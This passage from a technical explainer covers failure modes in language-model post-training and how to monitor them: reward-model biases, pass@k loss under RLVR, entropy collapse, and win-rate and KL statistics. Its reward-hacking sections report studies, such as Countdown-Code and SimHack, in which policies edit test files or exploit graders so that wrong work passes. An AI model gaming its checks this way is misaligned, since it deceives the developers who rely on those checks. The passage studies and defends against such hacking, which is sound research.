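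Even with a single starting model, a change in the scale of the scores can affect training. Halving every score, for example, leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty. Removing a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, so a policy trained on the corrected reward may differ partly because the penalty has become relatively stronger or weaker. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the scale of the scores before and after a correction.

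They also prove that a developer who knows the true reward and has a list of the spurious features can identify the outcome from the responses of both trained policies. This follows almost directly from how the outcomes are defined, which is in terms of those averages. In practice, the result shows developers which measurements to collect. For open-ended answers, they have to use human ratings or factual tests in place of the true reward.

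### Published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues retested two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-n. One, published by Zeyu Huang and colleagues in 2025, estimates how score varies with length across a set of responses and subtracts the length-related part from each score. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037.

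That correlation pools the responses to all prompts, whereas best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens with scores of 1 and 0, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens with scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The pooled correlation is zero, but best-of-n picks the shorter answer for both prompts.

The retest had a similar result. After the correction, the four most recent reward models favoured shorter answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers after the correction. The length-controlled win rate of the selected answers fell below its original level in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points in one case.

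Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference training. They found that true reward fell in at least one setting in five of them, including the papers by Singhal and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, although the evidence for two of the five comes from their own retests. Another 12 measured the trained policy's answers and reported an improvement, but didn't report enough about other biases to rule out a substitution. The remaining 13 didn't measure whether the policy's answers improved. None of the 30 therefore had enough evidence to establish that its mitigation worked, and none measured the trained policy's confidence.

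The review shows that papers claiming to have removed one bias usually don't establish what happened to the others. Their corrections may still work well without meeting the standard, which Lamparth and colleagues introduced after most of these papers had appeared.

A length penalty might also affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy. In the GRPO experiment, however, sycophancy didn't change significantly. A correlation between two features is therefore a reason to measure the second when penalising the first, but it isn't enough to predict that the second will change.

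Developers therefore have to check a correction on answers that the corrected policy generates. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward in best-of-n or a short training run, with at least two different starting models, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. Best-of-n takes less compute, and developers can score the same sampled answers with both the original and the corrected reward. The multiple-choice test in Lamparth and colleagues' own experiment missed the damage, which suggests that the check should include questions the model has to answer in its own words. This check covers only the features that the developer has thought to measure.

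## Rewards from tests, answer checkers and rubrics

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on rewards from a program that runs tests on code or compares an answer with the known solution. Such a program gives no credit for length, confidence or flattery, but if it checks only the final answer, it rewards a lucky guess with invented reasoning as much as a valid derivation. RLVR seemed to avoid the weaknesses of a learned reward model, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that people often assume its rewards are robust because they come from an objective program.

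Passing tests is evidence that a program is correct, but training can weaken that evidence. Suppose 20% of a policy's programs are correct and all of these pass the tests, while 5% of its incorrect programs also pass. Then 24% of all programs pass, and 83% of those are correct. Suppose training then changes the policy so that half of its incorrect programs pass these particular tests, but it doesn't solve any more problems. The pass rate rises to 60%, but only a third of the passing programs are correct.

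### One attempt or many

Training rewards each attempt separately, so it targets pass@1, or ordinary accuracy. Pass@k, which requires only one success in $k$ attempts, can fall at the same time, even if the checker never makes a mistake. If $p_x$ is the chance that one attempt solves problem $x$ and the attempts are independent:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - (1-p_x)^k\right]$$

The formula given earlier estimates this quantity from a finite number of attempts.

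Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, explains how the two can diverge by treating a policy as a mixture of solution strategies. Training makes each strategy more or less likely according to the share of problems it solves:

$$w_j(\tau) \propto w_j(0)\, e^{\tau f_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the probability of strategy $j$, $f_j$ is the share of problems it solves and $\tau$ is the amount of training. Suppose strategy A solves 80% of the problems and strategy B solves the other 20%. The starting model uses A in 10% of its attempts and B in 5%, and the rest solve nothing.

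| Amount of training, τ | Attempts using A | Attempts using B | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 52.3% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 35% | 5.3% | 29.0% | 84.4% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 79.7% | 80.2% | 81.5% |

At first, training takes probability only from the useless attempts, and all three measures improve. Later it also takes probability from B, and the policy loses most of its ability to solve the problems that need B. Someone who asks for a single answer is still much better off with the final policy. The loss matters if a program can check many attempts and keep one that passes, or if the developer plans more reinforcement learning, which needs occasional successes to learn from.

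### Whether training extends a model's abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
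|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They concluded that current methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already find, without adding new kinds of reasoning. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the starting model solved 23 at least once in many attempts. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions had a higher pass@k than its base at every k tested.

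A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a problem could guess the correct answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing doesn't explain much of the result there.

Their own tables also contain evidence against a general decline. With Reinforce++, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, pass@1 on the new problems rose from 10.2% to 28.0% and pass@256 from 69.1% to 69.7%. The gain in pass@256 is too small to show that the model acquired new abilities, but pass@1 can evidently rise a lot without pass@256 falling. According to Liu, other researchers think the trained model would pull ahead with more training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in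 LLMs* (2026) claims in its title that a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks, can take a model beyond its base.

Liu claims to settle the dispute with a theorem. If each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can, any gain in pass@1 must make at least one problem harder to solve. This condition is demanding, and the useless attempts in the example above violate it, which is why early training could improve results on every problem. Liu also gives a case where each strategy is the best on one kind of problem, yet shifting to a strong all-round strategy raises the average without lowering any result. Liu's theoretical model also assumes a fixed list of strategies, so a policy can't learn a new one. The theorem therefore explains how pass@k can fall, but it can't establish that reinforcement learning never adds an ability.

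### Falling entropy

As a policy concentrates on fewer ways of answering, its token entropy usually falls. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that in runs with no measures to preserve entropy, performance $R$ and entropy $H$ followed a simple curve:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to a run. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.8, performance is 0.26 at an entropy of 1 nat, 0.47 at 0.5 nats and 0.58 at 0.1 nats. At zero entropy the policy always writes the same answer to a prompt and can no longer explore, so the curve gives a ceiling of $b - a$, or 0.60.

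Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to the covariance between a token's probability and the change in its logit, which is proportional to its advantage. If a policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, its entropy is 0.61 nats. Rewarding the likelier token until its probability reaches 0.8 lowers entropy to 0.50, while rewarding the other until it reaches 0.4 raises entropy to 0.67. In their runs, training mostly raised the probability of tokens that were already likely.

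Two proposed remedies limit updates on tokens with high covariance. According to *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training library verl, they beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one. The predicted ceiling therefore seems to depend on the training method as well as the model.

The curve also doesn't show that low entropy limits performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that other researchers have improved performance by deliberately minimizing entropy. Yue and colleagues tested the link between entropy and pass@k by sampling more randomly from a trained model until its entropy matched the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss.

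*Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026) compared starting points for reinforcement learning on geometry problems. The model with the highest entropy scored 5.2 points higher than one of the other two on pass@16 but lower on pass@1. Its 2.0-point lead over the third model could have been chance. Token entropy can also stay high when a policy loses a strategy, because a policy that always solves problems the same way may still vary its wording. Liu derives Cui and colleagues' curve as a special case, but uses entropy over strategies, which training logs don't normally include.

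### Higher scores from random rewards

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues tested rewards that contain no information about correctness. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition.

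One proposed explanation for gains from random rewards is clipping, which limits how far each update can move a token's probability. Random rewards push a token up as often as down, so the pushes should cancel on average. But if the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can't reach, while its lower limit of 0.72 still restricts it. Likely tokens can therefore drift upward, which would strengthen behaviors the model already has. Shao and colleagues think one such behavior, reasoning in the style of computer code, helped Qwen. Critics later argued that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a useful signal, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

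Contamination is another explanation. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The Qwen model had probably seen many of the problems during pretraining. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gain to training that activates memorized shortcuts, which would explain why a model that had memorized answers didn't score higher from the start.

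The starting score may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that the official chat template, the fixed text placed around each question, substantially lowered the Qwen base models' accuracy. Suppose a model scores 50% with an unfamiliar template and 65% with a suitable prompt. If training raises its score to 70%, the apparent gain is 20 points, but a better prompt would have produced 15 of them. In the paper's experiment, the Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions improved only slightly with training.

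*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that random rewards can have an effect even when the training prompts contain no actual problems. It trained an OLMo-2 model on random tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the results differed sharply. Its explanation is that the instruction draws out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

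*Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. Developers can still check for all three explanations by running a control with random rewards, testing on problems newer than the model, and measuring the starting model with the prompt that suits it best. If the control improves as much as the main run, the main run's gain isn't evidence that the policy learned anything from the checker.

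### Rewards from rubrics

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a language model decide which ones a response meets. A common form of reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i g_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if the grader marks criterion $i$ as met and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for the right dose and 1 each for side effects and clarity. If the only error in a response is the dose and the grader misses it, the reward is 1.0 instead of 0.7.

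Wang and colleagues group rubric grading with learned reward models and model judges because a policy can exploit what each of them misses. A second grader that played no part in training can reveal a dose that the training grader overlooked. But if the response also recommends a dangerous combination of drugs and the rubric has no criterion for that, any grader who follows the rubric will miss it. A developer therefore needs to compare the training grader's scores with those of an independent grader using the same rubric, and with the judgments of experts who assess the whole answer. If only the training grader's scores rise, the policy is probably exploiting that grader. If both graders' scores rise but the experts see no improvement, the rubric is incomplete.

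In the story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the judges had no rubric, and one policy's rating from a separate gold model fell as training continued. A rubric narrows each decision a grader makes, which may reduce the grader's errors, but the policy still learns from whatever the grader accepts.

### Passing the test without solving the task

To measure how often a policy passes a check without solving the problem, researchers need a task where they can also compute the true result. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides one based on an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the test file. During training, it receives a reward for passing the test and a basic reward for format. A hidden check compares the solution with the original problem. An attempt counts as reward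 hacking if it passes the test but fails the hidden check, because the model has altered the test or the problem.

Only two of eight models trained directly with GRPO learned this kind of tampering. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these solutions (fewer than 200) involved tampering. After fine-tuning, the models still tampered in almost none of their attempts. During reinforcement learning, the tampering rate in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%, and genuine solutions became rarer. Both models exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever tampered, even after the same fine-tuning, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

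When Khalifa and colleagues removed the tampered examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero. The model solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other remedy. Telling the model not to tamper reduced hacking but also lowered its real performance, and with the stricter wording it stopped solving problems altogether.

A penalty for detected tampering worked better. It reduced the reward for a tampered pass from 1 to between 0.25 and 0.75, while an honest failure still earned 0. Such a penalty may not be enough on hard problems, because it relies on the policy sometimes finding real solutions. When GRPO computes advantages, it divides by the spread of the group's rewards, so if one of eight attempts tampers and the other seven fail, the tampered attempt has an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 0.25. If one of those seven instead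 solves the problem honestly, a reward of 0.25 gives the tampered attempt an advantage of only +0.28, compared with +2.56 for the honest solution.

The behaviour also carried over to HumanEval, an ordinary coding benchmark. Before training, a monitoring model flagged as hacking 3% of the programs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests. After reinforcement learning, it flagged 38%, or 15% with the largest penalty. The monitor's verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with people's.

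*Right in the Right Way* (2026) tried a different remedy in the same environment. It added a reward from a second network that learns to distinguish the policy's responses from demonstrations. Although 10% of the demonstrations involved hacking, the policy hacked very little and came close to the accuracy of one trained on the hidden check. Training on the test result alone quickly led to hacking. The method depends on most of the demonstrations being honest.

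Developers can prevent this kind of tampering by making the test file read-only. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that their environment covers only open manipulation in a single response, and that a policy might hide an exploit across many steps of a longer task.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before a training run begins, when hacking will take over. They define its onset as the first step at which a detector labels at least half of the policy's attempts as hacking. Their data come from 325 GRPO runs on coding problems with two sizes of Qwen3 model. The policy can pass by writing a weak test of its own in one environment and by fitting its program to the visible examples in the other.

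For each training problem, SimHack tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else, rather than simulating the network's weights. At every step, it draws attempts from these probabilities, calculates which ones GRPO would reinforce, and updates the probabilities for that problem and others. It estimates the size of these updates from a few completed runs.

SimHack used ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict the median onset for eight training setups with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of each setup. It also ranked the setups better, with a correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67. One setup had zero error under both methods, probably because its runs never reached the threshold and Deng and colleagues recorded the last step instead. Excluding that setup, the average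 errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

Sampling more attempts per problem often made hacking start earlier in training, but a higher rate of hacking before training didn't always do so. If a policy hacks in 0.5% of its attempts, 16 attempts have an 8% chance of including a hack that training could reinforce, and 64 attempts have a 27% chance. Starting with easy problems also tended to make hacking start earlier, perhaps because there are few honest solutions to reinforce instead once only hard problems remain.

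Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four new orders for the training problems. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the policies solved slightly more problems honestly before that point. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the larger model took 49, so the method saves compute only when a developer wants to compare several setups.

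SimHack's predictions require completed runs from the same environment in which a detector has already labelled the hacking, so it can't warn about an exploit the detector misses. Its threshold is also late for a safety limit, since half of the policy's attempts are already hacks by the time the policy reaches it.

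## What a monitoring suite measures and how to read it

Deng and colleagues could tell when hacking became dominant because a detector had labelled every attempt. Most post-training runs have no such detector, so developers combine several easier measurements, each of which detects failures that the others miss.

### Prompts, measurements and costs

A suite begins with a fixed set of prompts, say 500, that never appear in training. At each checkpoint the policy answers all of them with the same sampling settings, and the software saves the answers along with the measurements. With fixed prompts, a checkpoint can't look worse just because it drew harder ones. The starting model answers them too, which gives every measurement a baseline. Judging two separate sets of the starting model's answers against each other tests the evaluation, since the win rate should be close to 50%.

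| Measurement | What it detects | What it misses | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the starting model | Changes that a judge notices in typical answers | The judge's own biases, rare faults | 500 answers and 1,000 verdicts, with both orders |
| Length quantiles and truncation rate | Padding, endless answers, curt replies | Whether extra text is useful | Almost nothing once the answers exist |
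| KL divergence | How far the policy has moved, some bugs | Whether the move was an improvement | One pass of both models over the answers |
| Token entropy | Loss of variety, drift towards random text | Loss of a strategy when the wording still varies | Nothing beyond the same pass |
| Log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, separately | Likelihood displacement | Which responses gained the lost probability | One pass over a fixed set of pairs |
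| A second reward model kept out of training | Exploitation of faults peculiar to the first one | Faults that both reward models share | One pass over the answers, plus preference data held back from the first model |
| Task accuracy | Lost skills | Skills that no task covers | A few hundred short answers and a checking program |
| Answers read by people | Faults that nobody thought to measure | Rare faults, convincing errors | One to two hours for 50 answers |

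Ten checkpoints require 5,000 answers, 10,000 verdicts and up to 20 hours of reading. A developer can save money by running the cheap measurements at every checkpoint and using the judge and human readers only at every second or third.

Averages can hide a failure on only one kind of request. In Yuan's runs, for example, the model lost its ability to assign category labels but kept its other skills. Developers therefore also break results down by type of prompt, although the win rate for a category with only 50 prompts has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

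For length, quantiles are more informative than the mean. If 90% of answers have 200 tokens and the rest run to 2,000, the mean is 380, which describes neither group. In *The post-training instrument cluster*, a practitioner's guide, von Csefalvay (2025) also recommends comparing the mean length of all answers with the mean for answers that finished without being cut off. A wide gap suggests that many answers reached the length limit. He advises investigating when the mean length differs from the starting model's by more than 30%, or when more than 20% of answers hit the limit. These thresholds are rules of thumb from experience, and he presents no experiments to support them.

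The same guide treats a widening DPO margin as healthy whether the chosen reward rises or the rejected one falls. A reader who followed that advice would miss likelihood displacement, so the suite records the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately. Both healthy variety and random text can raise token entropy, so it also needs to be read alongside a second number, such as the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens, which Shi and colleagues tracked.

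Reading 50 random answers gives a 92% chance of finding at least one example of a fault that affects 5% of answers, but only a 22% chance if the fault affects 0.5%. It helps to also read the longest answers and those with the highest reward scores, where exploits are likely to be concentrated. Published examples should instead be typical. To avoid showing only flattering ones, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, generated 17 answers to each prompt and printed the one their reward model ranked in the middle.

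### Estimating KL divergence from samples

The KL divergence is an average over every response the policy could write, so software estimates it from the responses the policy did write. The simplest estimate for one response is the log-ratio of its two probabilities:

$$k_1 = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The average of $k_1$ over many responses approaches the true divergence. A single value is negative when the reference model assigns the response a higher probability than the policy does. The true divergence can't be negative, so if the average stays clearly below zero over a large sample, something is wrong. A common cause would be responses sampled from an old copy of the policy's weights.

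Small batches give noisy estimates of the divergence. When the log-ratios are roughly normal, their variance is twice the divergence. At a true divergence of 9 nats, their standard deviation is therefore 4.2 nats, so the estimate has a standard error of 0.75 nats with 32 responses and 0.19 nats with 500. At a true divergence of 0.1 nats, the standard error with 32 responses is 0.08 nats, almost as large as the divergence itself.

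John Schulman proposed an estimator that is often less noisy, and von Csefalvay notes that the training library TRL uses Schulman's approximation. With $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, it is:

$$k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log\rho$$

The last term is $k_1$. The added part, $\rho - 1$, averages zero under the policy, because multiplying each response's $\rho$ by the policy's probability gives the reference model's probabilities, which add up to 1. The addition therefore leaves the average unchanged, and it also keeps every value at or above zero. How much noise it removes depends on how far the policy has moved. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5:

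| Policy's probability of A | True KL divergence | Standard deviation of $k_1$ | Standard deviation of $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.0007 |
| 0.90 | 0.368 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 0.999 | 0.685 | 0.22 | 15.6 |

Near the start, $k_3$ is far more precise. In the first row, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take about 40,000 samples with $k_1$ and two with $k_3$. In the last row, the policy has almost stopped writing B, and nearly three quarters of the average of $k_3$ comes from the one sample in a thousand that is B. A batch of 200 samples contains no B 82% of the time, and the $k_3$ estimate is then 0.19, less than a third of the true value. The $k_3$ estimate can therefore look reassuringly low just after the policy has dropped a kind of answer. Both estimates can be logged from the same samples, and a persistent gap between them is a reason to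 take more.

Many programs apply these formulas to each token and then combine the results in one of several ways. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a total log-ratio of 10 nats, and another has 900 tokens and a total of 18. The average per response is 14 nats. Pooling all 1,000 tokens gives 0.028 nats per token, while averaging the two responses' per-token figures gives 0.06. If answers become longer but each token diverges as much as before, only the per-response figure rises.

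A developer can't interpret a threshold without knowing which of these figures it refers to. Von Csefalvay's example code prints a warning when the logged divergence exceeds 0.5, whichever figure the training software reports. If that means 0.5 nats per response, the code would flag best-of-16 sampling, whose divergence is 1.84 nats. If it means 0.5 nats per token, a policy could reach 100 nats on a 200-token answer before the warning appeared. In the training runs by Bai and colleagues, the divergence typically stayed below 100.

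### How precise a win rate is

If a policy's true win rate is $w$ and the evaluation has $n$ independent prompts with no ties, the standard error of the measured win rate is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

With 500 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error of the win rate is 2.24 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, or ±4.4 points. Narrowing the margin to ±2 points would take about 2,400 prompts, and ±1 point would take about 9,600. These margins cover only sampling error, so more prompts don't reduce a judge's bias towards confident or familiar answers.

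Comparing two checkpoints is harder, because both win rates have sampling error. If the developer tests each checkpoint on a separate set of 500 prompts, the difference between their win rates has a margin of error of about ±6 points. A checkpoint that is truly 3 points better then comes out ahead only 83% of the time.

Using the same prompts for both checkpoints usually narrows this margin. Suppose checkpoint A beats the starting model on 300 of 500 prompts and checkpoint B on 320, so B leads by 4 points. The margin on that lead depends on how many verdicts differ between the two checkpoints. If B won 60 prompts that A lost and lost 40 that A won, the margin is ±3.9 points, and the lead barely exceeds it. If those counts are 110 and 90, the margin is ±5.5 points, and the lead could easily be chance. Developers therefore need to save the verdict on each prompt as well as the total.

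A sequence of win rates such as 61%, 63%, 62% and 64% is consistent with no change, which is another reason to judge late checkpoints directly against each other.

### From patterns to likely causes

No single measurement identifies the cause of a divergence, but several together narrow the possibilities. The table includes the causes distinguished earlier (bugs, overfitting, mismatched objectives and over-optimization) and adds displacement and two kinds of exploitation.

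| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| First-step values are wrong, such as a KL divergence well above zero or a DPO loss far from 0.69 | Bug | Recompute the number for one example by hand |
| The margin widens as expected, but the win rate is below 50% from the first checkpoint | Bug, such as swapped preference labels | Read several pairs in the order the loss receives them |
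| The objective improves on training prompts or pairs and stalls on held-out ones | Overfitting | Test an earlier checkpoint or add data |
| The margin widens, the chosen log-probability falls and task accuracy drops | Displacement | Sample answers to training prompts to find out what replaced the chosen ones |
| Reward, length and truncation rise together, while accuracy stays flat or falls | Length exploitation | Compare answers of similar length |
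| The training reward rises while the second reward model's score falls, at a steady length | Reward-model exploitation | Read the answers with the highest training reward |
| Both reward models and the judge give higher scores, but readers find no improvement | An error that all three share | Change the labels or the instructions to labelers |

These are starting points for an investigation, since benign displacement or usefully longer answers can leave some of the same patterns.

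Wang and colleagues describe a more direct test for reward-model exploitation, called an evaluator stress test. During training, software changes the formatting of the policy's answers and, separately, damages their content, then measures how much each change affects the reward. If adding bullet points raises the reward by 0.4 and deleting the key fact lowers it by only 0.1, the recent gains in reward may well come from formatting.

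### An invented log with five checkpoints

The following numbers are invented. A developer trains a policy with PPO and evaluates it every 100 steps on 500 held-out prompts. The developer also measures task accuracy on 400 questions, and people read 50 answers at each checkpoint. The second reward model's average score has a standard error of 0.05. Before starting, the developer decided to stop the run if that score fell at two checkpoints in a row.

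| | Start | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward model | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Second reward model | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Win rate against the start | 50% | 57% | 63% | 65% | 66% | 62% |
| Median length, tokens | 180 | 190 | 205 | 230 | 290 | 360 |
| 90th percentile of length | 340 | 360 | 390 | 450 | 690 | 1,000 |
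| Truncated at 1,000 tokens | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 6% | 14% |
| KL divergence per response, nats | 0 | 4 | 9 | 15 | 26 | 41 |
| Token entropy, nats | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Chosen log-probability per token | −1.10 | −1.09 | −1.10 | −1.12 | −1.19 | −1.30 |
| Rejected log-probability per token | −1.20 | −1.21 | −1.23 | −1.26 | −1.33 | −1.44 |
| Task accuracy | 71% | 72% | 73% | 72% | 69% | 64% |
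| Answers with a serious fault, of 50 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 17 |

The run stops at step 500. Training reward is highest at step 500, win rate at step 400, the second reward model's score at step 300 and task accuracy at step 200, so the developer can't just pick the checkpoint with the best scores.

Step 500 is easy to rule out. The second reward model's score has fallen by 0.3 since step 300, about four times the standard error of that difference. Accuracy is down 8 points, and serious faults have more than tripled. The training reward still rises on held-out prompts, so the policy hasn't overfitted its training prompts. The policy is most likely exploiting the reward model, partly by writing longer answers. Longer answers explain only part of the rise in KL divergence, because the median answer grew by 57% after step 300 while the divergence per response grew by 173%. The readers found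 that many late answers end by repeating their main points and offering further help.

Step 400 has the highest win rate, but its one-point lead over step 300 is far too small to distinguish from chance. None of the other changes between these two checkpoints is conclusive alone. The second reward model's score fell by 0.1, or 1.4 standard errors, and the extra faults could be chance. But the developer rejects step 400 because accuracy, truncation, faults and the second reward model's score all got worse together, and the higher win rate may come from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

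That leaves steps 200 and 300. The developer has a judge compare their answers directly on 500 fresh prompts, in both orders, and step 300 wins 51% of the time, with a margin of error of ±4.4 points. This result doesn't show which is better, so the developer keeps step 200, which is closer to the starting model and gives shorter answers. On a third set of prompts, step 200 beats the starting model 60% of the time. The developer should report this figure rather than the 63% in the log, which was used in choosing the checkpoint.

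The log-probabilities were of little use here. Both fell by about 0.2 nats per token, as they would in almost any run that changed the policy's style.

### Evidence for the second reward model

The best-known test of a second reward model is the split-dataset experiment by Bai and colleagues. They trained seven policies, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and in every case the two reward models' scores agreed closely at first and later diverged, with the reward model used for training giving the higher score. In one run, the scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust to this.

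Divergence between the two scores is an early warning, but it isn't enough reason to stop training. If the second score rises more slowly than the first, it may only mean that some of the gain was measurement error, and the answers can still be improving. A fall in the second score is a much stronger warning.

Bai and colleagues call these experiments "not conclusive" because both reward models may fail in the same way. For example, their crowdworkers didn't do much fact-checking and often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, so a policy that invented links could score well with both reward models. Having people compare answers from saved checkpoints is a more rigorous test. Bai and colleagues did this for some runs, but they describe it as slow and expensive.

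The split also leaves each reward model with only half the comparisons to train on. A developer can hold back a smaller share, which makes the second model weaker, or use an existing reward model from another source.

Bai and colleagues also separated the reward by type of prompt, a useful measurement that needs no second model. Some of their early policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as advising a user who expressed slight displeasure to seek therapy. The policy's harmlessness scores were at the extreme upper end of the scores in the preference data, while its helpfulness scores were well within the normal range. An average over all prompts would have hidden this difference. Training had pushed the policy into a range of harmlessness scores where the reward model had few examples, while its helpfulness could still improve. Training on a larger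 share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

### Signals from inside the networks

Other researchers look for warning signs in the numbers a network computes internally. The Cluster Separation Index, from *InfoRM* (2024), requires a special reward model that first compresses each response into a short list of numbers. Training rewards this model for keeping information that predicts people's preferences and penalizes it for keeping anything else. Software then groups the policy's answers into clusters $C_i$ in this compressed space and measures the distance $d_i$ from each cluster's center to the nearest answer from the starting model:

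$$\text{CSI} = \sum_{i} |C_i|\, d_i$$

Suppose 100 answers form a single cluster at a distance of 0.2, which gives an index of 20. If ten of them move to a separate cluster at a distance of 6, the index rises to 78. In one run trained with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. On 16 datasets, outlying answers appeared when the index jumped. Most of the answers that GPT-4 judged over-optimized, for faults such as excessive caution or repetition, were among those outliers.

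Part of this agreement is built in, because the index measures how far clusters have moved away. The real finding is the link between outliers and bad answers, which rests on GPT-4's labels and on plots. The plots don't show how often a healthy run would set off an alarm. The method also fails with ordinary reward models, where outliers are often normal answers. *InfoRM* acknowledges that the signal is somewhat delayed.

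The paper proposes stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times the average of its previous changes. If earlier changes averaged 2, a change of more than 20 would stop training. A steady rise would never stop it, because each change would equal the average. The rule applies to changes in either direction, so a sudden fall in the index would also stop training.

A later measure by the same research group has a stated false-alarm rate. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an answer is from the center of the starting model's answers relative to their spread in that direction. In a two-dimensional space where the spread is 1 in one direction and 4 in the other, a point 4 units from the center is extreme in the narrow direction but ordinary in the wide one. If the starting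 model's answers are normally distributed, 0.03% of them would be at least as extreme as the point in the narrow direction, compared with 61% for the point in the wide direction. The software flags an answer when this percentage is below 1%, and the share of answers it flags is called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability.

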